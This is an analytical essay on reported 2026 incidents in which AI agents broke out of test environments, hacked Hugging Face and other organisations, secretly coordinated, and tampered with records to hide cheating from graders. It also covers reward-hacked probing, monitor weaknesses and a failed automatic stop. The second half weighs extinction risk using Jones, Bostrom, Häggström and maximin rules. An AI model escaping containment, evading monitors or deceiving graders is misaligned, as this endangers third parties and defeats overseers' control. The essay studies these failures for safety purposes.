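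Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face didn't yet know whose agent it was. OpenAI connected the attack to its models on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three breaches by its own models. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model had each taken part in hacking outside organisations during tests, according to *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026). *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) dates the earliest test to April and adds that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Meta reported a similar case in early August.

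ITPro also lists the hacking of an Australian government website among the admissions that followed the Hugging Face attack. California's later lawsuit against OpenAI may refer to the same case. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports the allegation that OpenAI's agents got into foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. If that is true, the people exposed were patients with no connection to AI development. But neither article dates the intrusion or explains what the developer had expected, so they give no basis for judging the developer's hazard analysis.

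On 20 September an OpenAI model in training was trying to identify someone from clues in a blog post. It got around the network restrictions and asked a public chatbot questions, but failed to identify the person. OpenAI described the incident in a report dated 25 September.

Five days is quick for the industry. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that developers have often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. On 16 September OpenAI published a disclosure framework, promising to lean towards disclosing incidents even when it isn't sure they matter.

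### What the developers had foreseen

Before July, OpenAI's published frameworks covered this kind of hazard only in general terms, under the broader risks of hacking and of models getting around human oversight. According to the technical report, the controls on the test environment were meant to address, among other things, "unauthorized or uncontrolled outbound network activity". OpenAI wrote that afterwards, but a company has little reason to close off a test environment unless it has considered that something might get out.

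OpenAI had foreseen an escape but relied on a safeguard that failed. It had also misjudged where an escape was most likely. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on frontier training runs and the internal use of frontier models, which it considered the riskiest work. The software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble was not running on the July tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

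For the same tests, OpenAI had switched off some of the protections that its customers' models have. It had good reason to, since a test with the protections on would understate what a model can do. But this made the tests among the most dangerous uses of the model, and OpenAI was watching them less closely than its routine work.

One part of the hazard, coordination between the agents, does seem to have been unforeseen. OpenAI had set up the agents to work separately, but they found ways to leave one another messages, share what they had discovered and divide the work. In the technical report, OpenAI calls this coordination unexpected.

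OpenAI had several chances to revise its analysis before the attack. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June on-call staff traced an alert from a security tool to agents in a hacking test, but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July investigators found that agents had taken over a shared software service. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day. AECL had made a similar mistake after the Therac-25 accident in Hamilton, when it modified the switch it suspected and returned the machine to service.

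Hindsight makes these warnings look clearer than they were, and security teams get many alerts that come to nothing. These are weaker excuses than usual here, because the staff who responded in June correctly worked out that agents were using the service in ways nobody had intended, and decided that this was tolerable. The leaders who handled the July response hadn't grasped how much the agents' messages mattered. OpenAI now accepts that it should have acted sooner on some of the early signs.

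The Anthropic breaches are harder to classify. ITPro traces "misconfigurations" behind incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI to one outside testing firm, Irregular. This suggests that someone planned limits for the tests but set them up wrongly, in which case the hazard was again foreseen and the safeguard failed. It is less clear whether Anthropic had considered what would happen if a contractor made such a mistake. In August OpenAI announced a review of how it works with outside testers, including how they agree on a test's scope and isolation.

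Before the September incident, OpenAI had assumed in its written safety case that the model had no route to the live internet and that the monitors would catch it if it found one, according to a company statement in Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026). The model did have a route, but the monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, as OpenAI had expected, and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run continued for about another two and a half hours because an automatic stop that staff were counting on did not happen, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026).

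This is the late shutdown that Carlucci and colleagues worked through in their STPA example. As OpenAI summarised it, the safety case covered detection, but detecting an escape prevents harm only if somebody stops the agent in time. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a rule for its most serious alerts, which required staff to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

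| Incident | Developer's disclosure | Was the hazard foreseen? | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July | 10 days after they first ran code there | Yes, except for the agents' cooperation | Isolation of the test, and the response to earlier alerts |
| Anthropic's models at three organisations, from April | Three to four months after the earliest test | Probably | The set-up of the tests |
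| OpenAI's training run, 20 September | 5 days | Yes, in the safety case | Network restrictions and the automatic stop |

### Pauses, a shelved release and a lawsuit

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on 20 July OpenAI shut down the service that ran its agents' code during training. Five days later it stopped all work on the research model that had led the attack. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August, when OpenAI published its report on the attack.

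After the September incident, OpenAI paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and abandoned the model that had reached the chatbot. It then had teams of agents attack its research environment. The agents got out of their enclosures, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to a company statement quoted in ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses the agents found, resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October.

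The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI acted on test results, so the public was never exposed to the hazard, whereas in July and September it stopped only after something had escaped.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misled the public about its safety and lost control of its agents more than 80 times. He wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An OpenAI spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed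 to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened.

A court has yet to test these allegations. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the one most relevant to hazard analysis, that the July attack was "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI can answer that its agents used software flaws nobody had known about, but an analyst can ask what would happen if the barrier failed without predicting the particular flaw. OpenAI's own account of May and June also shows that agents had already got past the barrier. This supports the claim that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack, but gives much less support to the claim that it acted knowingly, since the people who saw the early signs were often not the people who ran the response.

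### Warnings about stronger systems

OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot", and its critics think the warning applies to the company's entire approach to risk. They can point out that the September failure came after two months of repairs. When OpenAI attacked its own systems later that month, it found more ways out. In October METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, reported further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One of them could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that the two organisations had not verified this. Weak monitoring would be particularly serious because OpenAI's safety case relied on monitoring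 if isolation failed.

OpenAI had also been making the problem worse, and noticed only after the attack. When it reviewed the training runs that contributed to the research model, it found that attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding systems had become more common as training went on. Some of those attempts had earned rewards, which teaches a model to repeat them. So a model could become more inclined to break out while also getting better at it.

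On this reading, the problem is that safeguards designed for one model don't stay adequate for the next. OpenAI considered its defences good enough to resume training in October, but it more or less agreed with this view when it conceded, according to Exame, that future models may find other gaps.

### Ordinary security errors

The same events look less alarming to someone who works in computer security. The agents used passwords that people had left exposed on the internet and flaws in ordinary software. Akshat Bubna, the technology chief of the cloud company Modal, said that one of its customers had left a system open for anyone to run code on, and that the rogue agent had used it (quoted in Willison, 2026). Human hackers look for openings like these every day, and companies know how to close them.

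No one found that the agents wanted to do damage, either. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's investigation, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). The agents were trying to pass a test, and some refused to join in when they recognised that the others were breaking into real systems. OpenAI had also removed many of its normal protections. When it later ran a similar test with the ordinary ChatGPT set-up, it found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

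The reported costs and delay were modest for companies of this size. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power for OpenAI's investigation probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. The September pause lasted 11 days. The public also benefited somewhat, because OpenAI's agents found a security flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, and its developers have since released corrected versions.

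The best evidence for this reading is that OpenAI responded much faster the second time. In July, its agents had been on the internet for about 12 days before it began to contain them. In September, it stopped the run less than three hours after the monitoring system raised the alarm. OpenAI seems to have learned from its mistake, although the September case was also simpler, with a single agent and no attack on another company.

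Some of the other evidence is weaker than it first appears. The cost estimate covers only OpenAI's computing, and leaves out the work that fell on Hugging Face and on the more than 100 organisations that OpenAI has since notified about unauthorised activity by its agents. Harmless intentions don't limit the damage either, since the Therac-25 had no intentions at all. And a hundredfold improvement may not be enough when a company runs agents in large numbers. Suppose, with invented figures, that one run in ten would break into something without the protections and one in a thousand with them. The chance of at least one break-in over 1,000 independent runs would then be:

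1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

In July one success was often enough, because the agents passed their discoveries on to each other.

The two readings differ mainly over whether corrections can keep up with more capable models, and less over the facts. The security engineer is right that each fault was ordinary. But a bank that leaves a door unlocked faces much the same burglars each year, while each new AI model is better at exploiting such faults. OpenAI lost 11 days to an error in 2026, and the same error could do far more harm with a much stronger system.

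### What small incidents can show about a catastrophe

California accuses OpenAI of more than 80 losses of control, and OpenAI says today's models make "loss-of-control incidents" possible. Both mean that agents acted without authorisation until somebody stopped them. In discussions of existential catastrophe, the phrase means something much larger and permanent. Veiga reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report, written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, found early signs of some of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control. It called the likelihood of that outcome "unusually ambiguous".

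The incidents are good evidence about some of the early steps. Models have taken harmful actions that no human directed, cooperated when they were supposed to be separate, and taken over parts of the infrastructure they ran on. Some also tampered with their records to hide cheating from the software that graded them. These incidents disprove the claim that AI systems would do none of this without being told to.

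The later steps remain untested. To cause an existential catastrophe, agents would have to survive people's efforts to shut them down, gather resources for long enough to matter, and use those resources in a way that humanity could not reverse. The July agents did none of this, and OpenAI switched them off and locked away the model.

How far the incidents should change someone's estimate of the larger risk depends on how surprising they would be if that risk were small. Take a person who gives a 10% chance to the view that advanced AI will permanently escape human control. Suppose incidents like these were 90% likely to have happened by now if the view is right, and 80% likely if it is wrong, since careless testing would produce them either way. By Bayes' rule, the new estimate is:

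(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 0.11

The estimate has hardly moved. It would rise to 25% if the person had thought such incidents only 30% likely on the reassuring view. People who already expected agents to misbehave this way, including many who aren't worried about extinction, therefore have little reason to change their minds about that risk, while someone who was confident that developers could contain their models has more reason to.

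The number of incidents is also a poor measure of the risk. Eighty failures in the millions of runs OpenAI reviewed would be a very low rate, but that count excludes any failures that went unnoticed. The list also could not include an existential catastrophe, because people can study only the incidents they recover from.

OpenAI has identified several causes of the July attack, such as tasks that were impossible to complete and training that rewarded cheating. Removing these causes should make later models safer. It is harder to extrapolate from how well its monitoring worked. OpenAI's monitors did so well when it ran them over the records afterwards because the July agents wrote out their plans in plain words, even when they planned to deceive the software that graded them. The monitors would have much less to find if a more capable model kept such plans out of its written reasoning.

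## Expected value when the possible loss is everyone

Even with a reliable probability of catastrophe, people would still have to decide how much risk the benefits of more powerful AI justify. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) starts with a passenger in a taxi with two close family members when a bridge ahead begins to open for a ship. The driver asks whether to try to jump the gap. Any sane passenger would say no, because the jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

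Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman deciding in 2025 whether OpenAI should release GPT-5. He sees three differences, all of which he thinks strengthen the case for restraint: nobody knew the probability of an AI catastrophe, the stakes were vastly greater, and Altman hadn't asked the people he might put at risk. But the larger stakes include larger benefits. A 1% chance of death isn't worth taking to save five minutes, but it might be worth taking for a cure for a fatal disease.

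### Expected deaths and expected benefits

Suppose that releasing a model has a one in a million chance of killing all eight billion people alive. The expected number of deaths is:

0.000001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000

Häggström calls this "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. He doesn't treat the sum as decisive, since decision theorists disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by vast losses. He also accepts that some risks are too small to matter. He says crossing a street has more than a 1 in 10^30 chance of starting a chain of events that ends in a global catastrophe, and he wouldn't object to an AI model with a risk that low.

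A one in a million risk of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, roughly the number of people who die worldwide every 68 minutes. That figure leaves out the benefits of taking the risk. A model that helped researchers finish an important drug a year early could easily save more than 8,000 lives, so the risk might be worth taking for that model but not for a slightly better chatbot. At a 1% risk, the expected deaths rise to 80 million, more than the number of people who die worldwide in a year, and very few products could justify that.

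### The Faust parameter and repeated releases

Häggström reports that in 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the name "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction a person would accept in return for advanced AI. Aaronson put his own at 2%. He argued that many other things threaten to wipe out humanity, and that the hope of AI preventing them is worth this much risk.

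His argument depends on how large the other threats are and how much AI would reduce them. Suppose they have a 10% chance of ending humanity this century and a successful AI would halve that. Without AI, the chance of survival is 90%. With AI, it is 95% if the AI itself causes no catastrophe. If x is the chance that it does, AI improves humanity's odds when:

(1 − x) × 0.95 > 0.90, so x < 5.3%

Aaronson's 2% would pass easily. But if the other threats posed only a 1% risk, even an AI that removed them completely couldn't justify a 2% risk on grounds of survival alone.

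Häggström doesn't give his own Faust parameter, but says that it is far below the current risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. He also warns against applying the parameter to one release at a time. If a 2% risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably be acceptable for GPT-6 and for every new version of Claude and Gemini as well. Small risks add up over many releases, as they did over many Shuttle flights. If each of n independent releases has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one is:

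1 − (1 − p)^n

If each release carries a 2% risk, the cumulative risk is 18% after ten releases and passes one half at the 35th. Aaronson meant his 2% to cover continued AI development as a whole. Spread equally over 35 releases, that would be a risk of about 1 in 1,700 each.

The formula assumes that the risks are independent, which they probably aren't for similar models. Suppose there is a 10% chance that developers' methods of controlling AI are badly flawed, in which case each release has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, and that no release is dangerous if the methods are sound. A single release still has a 2% risk, but the total risk can never exceed 10%, however many models companies release. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates similarly separates high-risk worlds from low-risk ones, and thinks the best early sign of which kind we are in is whether it proves easy to make AI systems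 pursue the goals people intend.

In this example, ten releases without a catastrophe are also reassuring, because they lower the chance that the methods are flawed from 10% to about 1%. But the example gives every release the same risk. If more capable models are more dangerous, a formula that uses the risk of the early releases will understate the total risk.

### How much risk growth could justify

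In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones uses a formal model to ask how long a society should run an AI that makes people richer but has a constant yearly chance of killing everyone.

The model needs a measure of how good people's lives are at a given level of consumption, which economists call utility. Set today's consumption at 1 and the utility of being dead at 0. If consumption grows at a rate g and the yearly risk is d, then after T years consumption is e^(gT) and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−dT). Society wants the largest value of:

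e^(−dT) × u(c), where c = e^(gT)

Running the AI a little longer makes survivors richer but puts their whole lives at risk again. The gain in utility is g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the value of a little extra consumption. The expected loss is d × u(c). Society should stop when the two are equal:

g × c × u′(c) = d × u(c)

Suppose that AI raises consumption by 10% a year, the yearly risk is 1%, and a year of life is worth six times what a person consumes in a year. If every doubling of consumption is equally valuable, utility is logarithmic: u(c) = 6 + ln c. Then c × u′(c) is 1, ln c is 0.10T, and the stopping rule becomes:

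0.10 = 0.01 × (6 + 0.10T), so T = 40 years

Under logarithmic utility, growth that raises consumption about 55-fold over 40 years justifies a 33% chance of human extinction (1 − e^(−0.4)) over the same period.

The result changes a lot if the value of extra consumption falls faster as people get richer. Economists measure this with a curvature parameter, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. At a curvature of 2, the same assumptions give u(c) = 7 − 1/c, so utility can never exceed 7, however rich people become. Under the stopping rule, society stops when consumption reaches 11/7 of today's level, a 57% increase. Getting there takes about four and a half years and carries a total risk of 4%.

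The same utilities also give a break-even risk for a single decision to go ahead. If AI would raise utility from u(1) to u(c), but has a probability x of killing everyone first, the gamble breaks even when (1 − x) × u(c) = u(1). That gives:

x = 1 − u(1)/u(c)

If AI also lengthens lives, the ratio u(1)/u(c) must be multiplied by the old life expectancy divided by the new one. The table shows both calculations, which simplify the trade-off by counting a year of life the same whenever it comes.

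| Curvature | Best time to stop | Total risk by then | Break-even risk, consumption up tenfold | Break-even risk, unlimited consumption | Break-even risk, consumption up tenfold and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 33% | 28% | Approaches 100% | 64% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 4% | 13% | 14% | 57% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 2% | 8% | 8% | 54% |

At a curvature of 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies little more risk than a tenfold increase does, because people who already have plenty gain little from more. In these calculations, extra years of life don't lose value this way, so doubling everyone's remaining years would offset a 50% chance of losing them, whatever happened to consumption. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends much more on medicine than on economic growth.

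*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports the same sensitivity in a model where faster growth itself raises the danger of extinction. When curvature is above 1, society should tolerate very little risk, however much AI speeds up growth. When curvature is 1 or lower, society should tolerate much more risk, and how much depends on the speed of growth.

People give some evidence of the right curvature for the utility function when they buy insurance or accept dangerous work for higher pay, but nobody has observed them choosing between extinction and a 55-fold rise in consumption. Someone who cites Jones's model to show that a one in three risk is acceptable has assumed that extra consumption remains valuable even to people who are already very rich.

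### Risky surgery or Russian roulette

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) focuses on longer life. He rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, and prefers to compare it to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". A heart patient who refuses an operation isn't safe, because the disease will kill him within months. Similarly, everyone alive today will die, most of them from ageing or disease, which superintelligence might cure.

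Bostrom assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. If medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, they would live for 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence immediately then raises life expectancy, compared with never launching it, if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97%

A person who cared only about expected years of life should therefore accept a 96% chance of immediate death. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

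The arithmetic is correct, but the 97% depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. Bostrom considers that figure conservative, since superintelligence could also prevent accidents and infections. However, nobody has yet slowed human ageing nearly this much, and a successful launch wouldn't guarantee it. In one version of the paper, Bostrom says it is "clear" that developing superintelligence reasonably soon would raise our life expectancy, and in another he says "plausible", which is easier to defend.

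The 97% also treats the thousandth year of life as being as valuable as the next one. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once. He allows for this with a curvature of 0.26, a typical value from health economics. Applied to the simple choice between 40 years and 1,400, that lowers the break-even risk only to about 93%:

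1 − (40/1,400)^0.74 ≈ 0.93

A curvature of 0.9 would lower it to about 30%. The estimates from health economics come from people thinking about ordinary lifespans, so it's hard to know which value applies to a life of 1,400 years.

The surgery comparison works well for individuals, each of whom will die without treatment, but less well for humanity, which doesn't have a fatal illness. If nobody builds superintelligence, everyone alive today will eventually die, but their descendants will carry on. Bostrom's calculation ignores this difference. It counts a 50% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of a randomly chosen half of the population, although only the first could end human history.

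### What the calculation leaves out

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom acknowledges that he considers only people who already exist, and mostly only their own wellbeing. Jan Kulveit objects in a comment on LessWrong that people also want other things, such as for their children to have happy lives and for the world not to end. Kulveit thinks Bostrom imagines a social planner who decides when to develop superintelligence without asking people what they want.

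Bostrom answers that he does discuss people's concern for their families. Grandparents may want to wait for the sake of their grandchildren, but grandchildren may want to hurry for the sake of their grandparents, and he thinks these concerns may roughly cancel out. He also says he wants to work out what this moral view implies so that people can weigh it alongside others, and isn't defending it as the whole truth.

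In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström doesn't accept that defence. He worries that politicians and AI executives will treat the conclusions as advice, and says Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis before one that counts future generations. He thinks ordinary people offered a chance to live to 1,000 would reject even a 1% risk of everyone being killed. He offers no survey to support this, and some people, especially the seriously ill, might well accept that risk. His point about consent, which Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss, is stronger. A surgeon needs the patient's permission, however good the odds. Häggström concedes that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

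Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from hurrying than people who are young and comfortable. In his model, giving extra weight to the worst off generally shortens the optimal delay before launch. But a single launch exposes everyone to the same risk, so a healthy child can't wait for better odds while an elderly patient goes ahead.

Another commenter points out that death isn't the worst possible outcome. If a few powerful people controlled a superintelligence, they might use it to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom's basic calculation includes only long life and death. Adding an outcome worse than death would lower the break-even risk by an amount that depends on how bad and how likely that outcome is.

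These replies show that Bostrom's 97% isn't the risk people should accept once they consider everything they care about, but they don't refute his claim that people alive today could gain from accepting some risk.

### When future generations count

Häggström cites an estimate by Bostrom that, on conservative assumptions, 10^16 people could still live on Earth. If their lives count, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of 10 billion lives, rather than 8,000 if only people alive today count.

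The same numbers change Bostrom's comparison between launching at once and never launching. There would be 1.25 million future people for each person alive today. If each lived for 70 years, extinction would destroy 87.5 million future years of life per living person. Call the value of those years F, and assume for now that superintelligence would neither add to them nor improve them. The launch is worthwhile if:

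(1 − x) × (1,400 + F) > 40 + F, so x < 1,360 / (1,400 + F)

| Value of a future year of life, compared with a present one | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 97% |
| One millionth | 91% |
| One hundredth | 0.16%, or about 1 in 640 |
| The same | 0.0016%, or about 1 in 64,000 |

Future people can dominate the result even if a person values each of them far less than someone alive now. Valuing each at a hundredth as much is enough to lower the tolerable risk from 97% to less than 1%.

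One objection is that people who never exist can't miss anything, so failing to create them harms nobody. On this view, extinction is terrible because of what it does to the people it kills, and the expected loss goes back to 8,000 lives. Another objection is that 10^16 is a guess about a very distant future. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* argues that AI shouldn't get its own framework just because it could end humanity, since governments judge housing policy, medicine and even war with ordinary tools. Häggström has some sympathy for counting future people, but considers it an impractical detour because the threat to people alive today is reason enough to act.

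Future people might also gain from superintelligence. If it doubled the value of all future lives, perhaps by preventing later disasters, the break-even risk would be about 50%, so launching could still be worthwhile even with future people counted in full. Counting them mainly strengthens the case for waiting, because people living thousands of years from now would lose very little if superintelligence arrived 20 years late, but would never be born if it killed their ancestors. Bostrom showed in 2003 that, if future people count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction.

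People alive today may want humanity to continue whether or not philosophers count future lives directly. In the LessWrong discussion, Oliver Habryka argues that they clearly do, citing government plans to contain nuclear waste for hundreds of years. Another participant replies that birth rates are falling and that governments have been slow to act on climate change. He also cites a study by Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked in the simplest way didn't find extinction uniquely bad. Both sides have some evidence. But people can care less about the distant future than about their parents and still care about it a good deal, and the table shows that even a little concern for it changes the answer.

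### Going ahead now or waiting

Most people would rather launch later and more safely than launch now or never. Bostrom models this third option too. Waiting gives researchers time to reduce the risk, but people continue to die in the meantime.

Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 20% and that safety work reduces it by a tenth each year. Waiting for a year would lower it from 20% to 18%, a gain of two percentage points. Bostrom's 40 years of remaining life imply that 2.5% of people die each year. They lose the 80% chance that an immediate launch would have succeeded, so the cost is:

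0.025 × 0.80 = 0.02

The loss from waiting is also two percentage points, so there is little reason to wait long. Bostrom's exact answer is eight months. If the risk started at 50%, a year's work would remove five points and the loss from waiting would be only about one, so a much longer delay would be worthwhile. The table gives the best delays in his basic model, where only the life expectancy of people alive today matters.

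| Yearly reduction in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Launching at once is usually best when safety progress is very slow, because waiting reduces the risk so little, and a long wait is unnecessary when progress is very fast. Someone who cares less about the distant future should often wait longer, because the extra centuries of life count for less. With a 3% yearly discount, a starting risk of 50% and no safety progress, it would be best never to launch.

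The basic model probably exaggerates the cost of a short delay. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population, not 2.5%. He gets the higher rate by assuming that everyone has the same chance of dying each year, whereas most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now. The correction matters a great deal. If m is the yearly death rate and k is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk, waiting stops being worthwhile when the risk has fallen to roughly:

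m / (k + m)

A yearly reduction of 10% corresponds to a k of 0.105. The best time to launch is then when the risk falls to about 19% with Bostrom's death rate of 2.5%, or about 7% with the actual rate of 0.8%. If the risk starts at 20%, using the actual rate would lengthen the best wait from eight months to about ten years, or somewhat less because today's population would be getting older.

If only the survival of humanity matters, m in the formula becomes the yearly chance that something other than AI causes extinction, because only that could make waiting fatal for humanity. If this chance is 0.1%, the best time to launch is when the risk from AI has fallen to about 0.9%. At the same rate of safety progress, reaching that level from 20% would take about 29 years. So two people who agree about the danger of AI and the speed of safety research can still disagree about whether to wait months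 or decades.

These results are also easy to get wrong. Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model to include pauses in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*. In August 2025 he reported that an error in his code had made it return answers that were better than nearby ones but not the best overall. With the error corrected, pausing became worthwhile in some cases where his published table had shown no pause.

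Waiting is dangerous if existing AI systems can do serious harm. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) separates the danger of moving to more capable systems from the danger of living with the current ones. A pause stops only the first, so an extra month is worthwhile if the safety work done in that time removes more danger from later development than people face from current systems during that month. This assumes that the company resumes development at its old pace. If computing power has grown during the pause, development may resume faster, and some of the benefit could disappear.

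The timing of a pause also matters. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest once people have the dangerous system itself to study, so he would move quickly until superintelligence is possible and then pause before deploying it widely. In one of his scenarios, the system already exists and carries a 20% risk. Safety work reduces that risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for the next year, and much more slowly after that. The best pause is then 1.3 years, but he assumed these rates. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face also showed that even testing a model can be dangerous if it gets out, so anyone who hurries towards a more powerful system to study it must be able to contain it first.

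A single company may not be able to pause for that long. Bostrom notes that the leading developer's advantage is only a few months, so a company that stopped for 1.3 years would probably lose its lead. The pause would then require an agreement among competitors or an order from governments, which creates other risks. Development might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. A pause that came too early could also make people less willing to support one later, when it would do more good. A temporary ban might become permanent, which would deprive future generations of the benefits as well.

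It is also better to use evidence to decide when to launch than to fix the delay in advance. When Bostrom adds safety tests to his model, the best plan is to launch sooner if the tests go well and later if they go badly. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. Bostrom points out that this works only if the people in charge are willing to change their plans after a bad result.

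## Decision rules for unknown odds and total losses

The calculations in the previous section started from a probability of catastrophe, but nobody has a reliable estimate of it for frontier AI. Economists and philosophers have proposed rules for choosing when the odds are unknown, and others that give bad outcomes extra weight even when the odds are known. One example shows where these rules lead to different choices.

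Suppose a government can let developers proceed with a much more powerful AI system or make them wait. Extinction scores 0, success 100 and waiting 90, and we assume for now that waiting is safe. If q is the chance that proceeding causes extinction, the expected value of proceeding is 100 × (1 − q), which is more than 90 when q is below 10%. The scores are invented, but Jones's model gives a similar break-even risk for a tenfold rise in consumption at a curvature of 2 or 3. The government's advisers think the risk is between 1% and 25%, with a best guess of 7%. At 7%, proceeding is worth 93, so a government that maximises expected value goes ahead.

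If the advisers' whole range were above or below 10%, their best guess wouldn't matter. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, gives the example of a regulation that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. Regulators should adopt it even if they have no idea how likely each benefit is, because even the lowest exceeds the cost. The advisers' range includes 10%, so this reasoning doesn't help them.

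Another old suggestion is to treat every outcome as equally likely. Extinction then has a probability of 50%, and the government should wait. But if the advisers divided success into "great success" and "modest success", the probability of extinction would drop to 33% although nothing had changed. Sunstein calls the rule arbitrary.

### Judging each option by its worst outcome

The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of proceeding is 0 and the worst outcome of waiting is 90, so the government waits. It would still wait if the risk were one in a trillion and success were worth a million points. The same rule would forbid crossing a street for pleasure, because doing so carries a small risk of death.

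The philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice, thought it suited only special circumstances. In 2006 Stephen Gardiner adapted Rawls's conditions into a precautionary principle. Sunstein quotes his example, a choice between an option that ends with either $100 or being shot and one that ends with either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea of the odds should take the slap on the wrist. Gardiner recommends maximin when:

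- nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes;
- the people choosing care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees;
- the other option could lead to an outcome they can hardly accept;
- the threat is realistic.

Extinction is clearly unacceptable, and nobody has a reliable probability for it. People disagree about whether the threat is realistic and about the gains from AI. Sunstein thinks eliminating AI's worst cases would sacrifice extraordinary benefits in money, health and safety. Most of the benefits would still arrive after a pause, so Gardiner's principle supports a one-year delay more easily than a permanent halt.

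Sunstein warns against using maximin when precautions are expensive. The rule would require a government to ban a technology that might bring $2 billion a year because at worst it might lose $10 million. A society facing a thousand conceivable catastrophes could spend everything on preventing one and have nothing left for a less terrible hazard with a 90% chance of happening. He also notes that two standard examples of when to use maximin, genetically modified crops and nuclear power, now look out of date.

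But Sunstein rejects the economists' objection that maximin makes sense only for people with infinite aversion to risk. The objection assumes that people always have probabilities, because an observer can infer them from their choices. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors. He cites the philosopher Jon Elster, who said a political scientist could put a number on the chance that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would think of acting on it.

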